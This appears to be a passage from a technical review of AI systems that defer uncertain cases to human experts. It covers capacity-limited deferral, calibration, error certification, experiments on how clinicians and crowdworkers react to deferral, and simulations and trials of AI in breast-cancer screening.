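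If reviewers can read only a fixed share of the cases, the best rule ranks all cases by $a_H(x) - a_M(x)$ and defers those at the top. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that such a limit has the same effect as a suitable cost $c$. If the specialist in the earlier example has time for only 200 cases, deferring cases from band D reduces errors from 192 with the machine alone to 156. A confidence threshold would defer band E instead and increase errors to 202.

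Even if the average share of deferred cases is limited, too many may be deferred on a given day. Suppose a hospital receives 100 scans a day, has time to read 30 and chooses a threshold that defers 30% on average. If the scans are independent, the machine will defer more than 30 on about 45% of days. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore sets a maximum number of cases for each expert in each batch, where a batch might be one day's work.

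Whether to defer a case also depends on how many cases are already waiting, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes a penalty for waiting in its objective. The same case might be worth deferring in the morning but not in the afternoon, when the queue is longer. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most deferral rules use expert decisions collected beforehand. Its method instead learns each agent's abilities during use, while keeping each agent within its long-run capacity.

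### How finely must the deferral rule be calibrated?

A hospital can't measure a radiologist's accuracy on every possible scan, so it has to use averages over groups of scans. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) show how fine the groups must be. Their system estimates the person's chance of being right and defers to the person when that chance exceeds the machine's confidence. The estimate is calibrated for a grouping if it equals the person's average accuracy within each group. They prove that, with a calibrated estimate, the system's error is as low as possible if and only if no group mixes cases the person should decide with cases the machine should decide.

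For example, the radiologist with 72% accuracy in band D might be right on 90% of the 100 scans from an older scanner and 54% of the 100 from a newer one, while the machine is right on 70% of both. A single calibrated estimate for the whole band is 0.72, which is higher than the machine's 0.70, so the system defers all 200 scans and the radiologist makes 56 errors. With a separate calibrated estimate for each scanner, the system defers only the older scanner's images. The radiologist then makes 10 errors and the machine makes 30, for a total of 40.

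The theorem also requires the groups to separate cases by the machine's level of confidence. To make this possible, Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the deferral rule the machine's output as an input. A learned rule can still make no use of that input, so a designer should check that the groups do separate the cases this way.

The groups must be finer when a person's accuracy varies more finely from case to case. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the system may eventually have to capture so much of the person's expertise that it no longer needs the person. This seems too strong, since a system can learn that a radiologist is reliable on a certain kind of scan without learning what the radiologist would see in it.

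The problem is harder when only the person has the relevant information. Suppose the radiologist's accuracy in band D depends on whether they remember the patient, instead of on the scanner. The system has no record of this, so it can't separate the two halves of the band, however much data it collects. It will make at least 56 errors, but could make as few as 40 if it had that information. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the model or the person is more likely to be right.

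Their formula keeps the machine's chance of being right fixed while the hidden information varies. In practice, a patient's history would often also be related to whether the machine's answer is right, so the loss could be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

For such cases, Nalisnick and colleagues favour combining the person's answer with the machine's. The person's private information then affects the result without the system having to identify when that information is useful. But someone has to read every case, which loses the labour savings of deferral.

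In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the possible gain in accuracy is achieved by practical rules for choosing between human and AI answers. People and AI models judged 3,957 items on tasks such as detecting deception or unsafe actions by an AI system. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right on 78.0%.

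Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination, average accuracy was 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. Weak confidence signals may be one reason, since the AUROC of Sonnet's stated confidence was only 0.73. They chose tasks on which both people and models make many mistakes, so the possible gain is probably smaller on easier tasks.

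### Certifying the system error

We can certify the system error directly by fixing the deferral rule, taking a random sample of cases, and counting how many end with a wrong answer, regardless of who gave it. The binomial bound for selective risk then applies to all the sampled cases instead of only the accepted ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this bound for a system that routes questions between two ways of answering, where fixed thresholds add no randomness. The bound also applies with a human fallback, provided the cases, together with the human answers to them, are independent draws from the conditions of future use.

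In the five-band example with 1,000 sampled cases and $\delta = 0.05$, 122 errors give an upper limit of about 14.0% on the system error, and 178 errors give about 19.9%.

Choosing among several deferral rules requires a correction for the number of rules, and *Learn then Test* (2021) provides a general method for this. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the user can choose which risk to control, regardless of the model's quality. That risk can therefore be the final error of the human and machine together.

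Testing thresholds from strict to loose works well for selective risk but can fail for the error rate of the whole system. At the strictest threshold the person decides every case, so if the person's error rate is above the target, the procedure stops at once. With a target of 15% and the radiologist who is wrong 20% of the time in every band, it would stop before testing the threshold that gives 60% coverage, which meets the target.

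To certify one fixed rule, a hospital needs the true label of every sampled case and a radiologist's decision on each deferred one. To choose among several rules, it needs the radiologist's decisions on all cases that any of the rules would defer. The true labels must come from a source other than the radiologist's reading, such as a biopsy or a panel of experts. If the hospital uses the reading as the true label, the radiologist's measured error rate will be zero even if some readings are wrong.

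The decisions should come from the normal workflow, because people may decide a case differently when they know a machine has passed it on. The decisions should also come from enough people. A thousand scans read by three radiologists are good evidence about those three but weak evidence about a department of fifty.

A hospital that has a certificate for the accepted cases can add one for the deferred cases. Suppose the machine accepts 78% of scans with a certified error rate of at most 1%. A panel checks 200 randomly chosen deferred scans and finds that the radiologists misread 20. The binomial bound at $\delta = 0.025$ limits the radiologists' error rate on deferred scans to 15.0%. If the coverage is exactly 78%, the system error is then at most 0.0078 + 0.22 × 0.150, or 4.1%, instead of 22.8%. The chance that the procedure gives a false limit is at most 0.025 plus the $\delta$ of the machine's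 certificate.

Showing that deferral improves on the machine alone can take much more data. Deferring to the radiologist who is right on 72% of band D and 60% of band E removes only 14 errors per 1,000 cases. If the radiologist and the machine make their mistakes independently within each band, a hospital would need about 5,700 cases for an 80% chance of detecting this improvement with a one-sided test at the 5% level. About 2,300 of those cases would be deferred, and the hospital would have to record both the machine's and the radiologist's answers on them.

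## How well do people decide the cases handed to them?

To estimate the accuracy of a system with deferral, researchers usually take cases that people have already decided, run the classifier on them, and use the recorded human answer wherever the classifier abstains. Mozannar and Sontag's CIFAR-10 experiment worked this way, with labels from crowdworkers who knew nothing about the classifier. This method assumes that people who know the classifier has abstained will decide as they would without a classifier. If they don't, the estimated human error rate on deferred cases will be wrong, and so will the estimated error rate of the whole system.

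### An experiment with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians treated simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), for which the standard treatments are antibiotics, diuretics and steroids respectively. A patient can have any combination of these conditions or none, so each patient requires three separate decisions.

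The researchers wrote 45 cases from patient records, including the medical history, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. At least four physicians had reviewed each record to settle the correct diagnoses. An AI model then scored each patient from 0 to 100 on each condition, for a total of 135 predictions. Using the known diagnoses, the researchers picked out 28 predictions that were only 10% accurate. The other 107 were 91% accurate.

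Each clinician decided nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 bad predictions. Three of the six cases contained at least one bad prediction. Before starting, the second group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

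On the 28 conditions with bad predictions, the results were:

| | Treatment accuracy | Missed treatments | Needless treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Missed treatments are counted as a share of the decisions where the patient had the condition, and needless treatments as a share of those where the patient did not. Seeing the wrong predictions made both errors more common. Withholding those predictions brought needless treatments back to about the level without AI. Missed treatments, however, stayed about 11 percentage points above their level without AI, a statistically significant difference, so clinicians who saw a deferral did not decide as they would have without AI.

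The evidence on overall accuracy is weaker. The gap between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide (40% to 69% and 47% to 75%). The study also preregistered diagnostic accuracy, not treatment accuracy, as its primary outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions shown and 62% with them withheld, so withholding them undid almost all of the harm to diagnostic accuracy. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% when the model deferred, but the increase was not significant.

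The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could have contributed to the rise in missed treatments. The fairest comparison is between the two randomised groups, which differed in needless treatments (55% against 41%) but barely in missed treatments (41% against 42%). Withholding a wrong prediction seems to have reduced overtreatment but not undertreatment.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. Some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. Others may have given more weight to the conditions for which they could still see a prediction.

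In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% among the 181 clinicians who had never used a clinical decision-support tool, but only from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Experience might help people interpret deferrals correctly, but the researchers did not test the difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians.

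### What the changed behaviour costs

These results allow a rough estimate of how much the assumption matters. If the machine had made the 107 more reliable decisions itself and clinicians had made only the other 28, the system error would have been 15.0% with the clinicians' accuracy without AI (62%) and 16.5% with their accuracy after a deferral (55%). The simulation would underestimate the error by about 1.5 percentage points, if the fall in accuracy is real.

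In the experiment, clinicians made all the decisions, and the model only advised them. On the 107 predictions that both groups saw, their accuracy rose from 76% without AI to 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group that saw a selection. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with all predictions and 77% with the selection. Selective advice may have helped overall while leaving more patients untreated for the withheld conditions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may do more harm in respiratory failure than giving an unnecessary one.

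The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so that they could measure how people react to a deferral separately from how well a confidence score works. A real system wouldn't have those diagnoses, and its threshold would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones. The gain from 73% to 77% is therefore probably optimistic.

### When a message about deferral helped

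An earlier experiment found that telling people about a deferral made them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Animals can be distant, camouflaged or partly out of the frame, and many photographs are empty because wind or heat set off the camera.

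Each participant judged 80 photographs on which a model had deferred. The researchers chose them so that the model's own answer was right on exactly half. For each photograph, they either mentioned the deferral or did not, and either showed the model's answer or did not. Every participant saw 20 photographs in each of the four conditions. Their accuracy was as follows, with the figures in the last column calculated from the published averages:

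| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points when the model's answer was hidden. Bondi and colleagues think participants inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long participants looked at each photograph.

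Showing the model's answer lowered accuracy, even though the model was right half the time. When participants saw the answer without any mention of deferral, they did 5.1 points better on photographs the model got right and 8.7 points worse on those it got wrong. Wrong answers probably had the larger effect because they had more chances to change people's minds. People already agreed with the model on 70% of the photographs it got right, but on only 45% of those it got wrong. Participants also followed the model more when they were unsure of their own answer.

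### Why the two experiments differ

Both experiments suggest that it is better to hide a doubtful prediction than to show it. They differ on whether people do better or worse after a deferral than they would otherwise, partly because they used different baselines. The clinicians decided their first three cases before they had heard of the AI. The Serengeti participants had already practised with the AI, and the photographs without a message were mixed with others marked as deferred, so they may have seemed easier by contrast and received less attention. The Serengeti experiment had no condition without AI, so it measured only the effect of a message within an AI-assisted task.

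The tasks also differed. Serengeti participants who saw only that the model had deferred had to judge from the photograph alone. A clinician might see that the model rated pneumonia as likely and deferred on heart failure. The clinician might then look less hard for a second explanation of the patient's breathlessness. This would explain why missed treatments stayed high, but nobody has tested it by giving the same clinicians cases with one question and cases with several.

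Third, the researchers measured different things. The wildlife results above are overall accuracies on photographs, half of which contained animals, so a rise in missed animals and a fall in false alarms could have cancelled out, as similar changes did for the clinicians. Their accuracy was almost the same with deferrals as without AI, although missed diagnoses rose by 7 points and false ones fell by 7.

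The results probably also depend on who the participants are. Bondi and colleagues gave their survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. Both were more accurate when told about the deferral, though the other effects were slightly different. The researchers don't expect their exact results to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise. A hospital can't assume from either study that a particular message will help its own staff.

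### Harder cases

Past accuracy can also mislead, regardless of the message, because deferred cases are often harder for people too, as the CIFAR-10 labels showed. Without AI, the clinicians made the right treatment decision on 76% of the conditions that the model mostly predicted correctly, but on only 62% of those it mostly got wrong. When the Serengeti participants could not see the model's answer, they were right on 66% of the photographs the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong.

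In the wildlife project's records, individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the photographs used to set the deferral thresholds. The online participants were right on only 58.4% of the deferred photographs they saw without a message. Difficulty can't explain all of this gap, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the model misclassified.

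The model deferred 1,297 photographs from a test set of about 150,000, and its own answers would have been right on 57.7% of them. If the 80 photographs in the experiment were typical of those the model got right and those it got wrong, people like the online participants would have been right on about 60% of the 1,297. Sending them these photographs would have gained only about 25 right answers in 150,000. Someone who used the volunteers' 96.1% accuracy instead would have expected a gain of about 500. A simulation avoids this mistake if it uses people's recorded decisions on the deferred cases.

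### More positives and a different workload

Deferral also changes the share of positives among the cases people see. About 30% of the Serengeti photographs contain an animal, compared with 46% of the deferred ones. This can change the human error rate even if people's skill stays the same. Suppose a radiologist detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy patients. If 1% of the patients have cancer, the radiologist is wrong on about 5% of cases. If the machine clears most of the healthy patients and 30% of the rest have cancer, the radiologist is wrong on 9.5%.

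People may also report a disease more readily when they know it is common among the cases in front of them. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, deliberately used this effect by letting radiologists see the AI's risk score for each woman (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The researchers hoped this would reduce false alarms among low-risk women and missed cancers among high-risk women. They did not test this part of the design separately, so the trial can't show how large the effect was.

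Recorded decisions can't capture such a change, even if the simulation uses only the deferred cases, because the people who made those decisions saw the difficult cases scattered among many easy ones. Someone who gets only the cases a classifier defers sees mostly difficult ones.

Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would also cut people's monthly workload from 109,000 photographs to about 1,000, and from 302 hours to 3. But the 302-hour figure is based on ten seconds per photograph, and they say an easy one takes about one second. If all the photographs people no longer had to check were easy, the full set would take about 33 hours, and the system would reduce the time by about 91% rather than 99%.

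Fewer cases could give people more time for each one, but a day of only hard cases could be more tiring. Neither experiment varied the workload, so they provide no direct evidence on which effect is larger. The clinicians rated the same kind of case slightly harder when the model deferred than without AI (an average of 1.27 versus 1.17 on a four-point scale), but this small difference in perceived difficulty doesn't show that more work made them less accurate.

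### Breast screening simulated from past decisions

Deferral suits medical screening because radiologists read many mammograms and most show no cancer. In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, and further discussion or a third reader settles doubtful cases.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated deferral with records from the German national screening programme. Their AI system labels a mammogram normal if its score is below a lower threshold and suspicious if its score is above an upper one. It refers the rest to a radiologist without showing its own assessment.

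The main test used 82,851 examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. A single radiologist had detected 87.2% of the cancers (the sensitivity) and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women (the specificity). The AI alone did worse, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. The radiologist and AI together did better than either alone, with 89.8% and 94.3%. The AI correctly labelled 63.0% of examinations as normal.

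The trade-off changed with stricter or looser thresholds. One pair of thresholds raised sensitivity to 93.3%, but specificity fell to 91.0% and the AI could clear only 44.5% of examinations. Another pair let the AI clear 73.8%, with a sensitivity of 88.3% and a specificity of 95.2%.

The simulation assumes that radiologists would judge the referred mammograms exactly as they had in the past and would accept every confident decision by the AI. In the workflow Leibig and colleagues have in mind, radiologists would see a prepared normal report or a warning, and could overrule either. Correcting the AI's mistakes would make the results better than the simulation predicts, while dismissing correct warnings would make them worse.

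The dataset also left out interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, so screening had found every cancer in the test. The simulation shows that the AI can catch cancers that one of the two readers missed, but not whether it would catch those that both missed.

### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed CoDoC, a system that works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). For each confidence score, CoDoC uses past cases to estimate whether the model or the clinicians would do better, which approximates the optimal deferral rule. The user sets the relative weight of sensitivity and specificity. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid relying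 on a handful of cancers at any one score.

The UK test set contained screening records of 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. With CoDoC deferring to double reading, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, and the average number of readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's summary reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although these specificities imply about 20%.

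With other settings, CoDoC raised sensitivity to 71.0%, but specificity fell to 95.1%. The researchers describe this specificity as non-inferior to double reading because their test allowed a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is wide for screening, where nearly all the women are healthy and each one-point fall in specificity means about ten more false alarms for every 1,000 women.

The researchers also tested CoDoC on the cases of individual UK radiologists whose decisions it had not learned from, and it improved sensitivity, specificity or both for each of them. This is evidence that a deferral rule can still work when the staff changes. But these radiologists had also made their decisions without CoDoC, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to a deferral.

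Deferral did not always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI systems but not the two most accurate. Even when the researchers let a more flexible deferral rule learn from the test answers, it hardly improved on those two. A rule based on the AI's confidence could not pick out enough cases where the radiologists would do better.

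All of these results come from past decisions. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical" when it announced the work, and Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies are still needed to confirm the benefit.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher, and radiologists were supposed to look at these marks only after examining the images themselves.

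A radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for more tests. The AI decided only whether a mammogram got a second reading. In selective classification terms, its coverage was zero, so the trial did not test a system that decides some cases without human review.

Hernström and colleagues report that the AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The number of false positives was almost the same, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group.

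Radiologists had instructions to call back women the AI placed in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. The AI group would probably have had many more false positives if the AI had made these decisions itself.

The latest results cover the two years after screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or 82 and 93 cancers according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the difference could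 be due to chance.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity should be interpreted with caution, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. The groups were randomized and should have contained about the same number of tumours, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may have been valuable, or it may have led to treatment for some tumours that would never have caused harm.

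Most of the additional tumours were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive kind, which suggests that screening found cancers early. But the trial covered only one round of screening, according to the health-care publication AJMC, so it can't show whether fewer cancers appeared in the next one.

### What the trial can say about the simulations

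The table compares the three breast-screening studies. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without AI and the second with it.

| | German simulation | CoDoC, UK simulation | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Past decisions | Past decisions | Randomised trial |
| Size | 82,851 examinations | 25,856 women | 105,915 women analysed |
| Decided by AI alone | At least 63% | About two thirds | None |
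| Readings per case | 1 to 0.37 or less | 2.1 to 0.7 | 2.07 to 1.15 |
| Sensitivity | 87.2% to 89.8% | 67.6% to 68.3% | 73.8% to 80.5% |
| Specificity | 93.4% to 94.3% | 96.1% to 96.9% | 98.5% in both groups |

The sensitivities are not comparable between studies. The German figure includes only cancers found by screening, the UK figure includes cancers diagnosed up to 39 months after the mammogram, and MASAI followed women for two years. The German simulation also starts from a single reader, while the other two studies start from double reading.

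MASAI supports the idea that AI can direct radiologists' time to the mammograms that need it most. It doesn't confirm either simulation's estimate of what would happen if no radiologist read the easy cases. It also can't show which part of the new procedure led radiologists to find the extra cancers, because they saw risk scores and marks and had fewer mammograms to read at the same time.

The radiologists may also have changed how they worked during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives detection rates for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these women from the final totals gives rates of about 7.2 and 4.5 for the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to read with AI and trusted it more. That is plausible, but the increase is small enough to be due to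 chance.

Having no radiologist read low-scoring mammograms would be a much larger step than dropping the second reading. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study of the AI product used in MASAI, found that the version from the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. If no radiologist had read the mammograms with lower scores, screening would have missed the other 12.9%. A newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the detected cancers, so about one in fifteen would still be in the unread mammograms.
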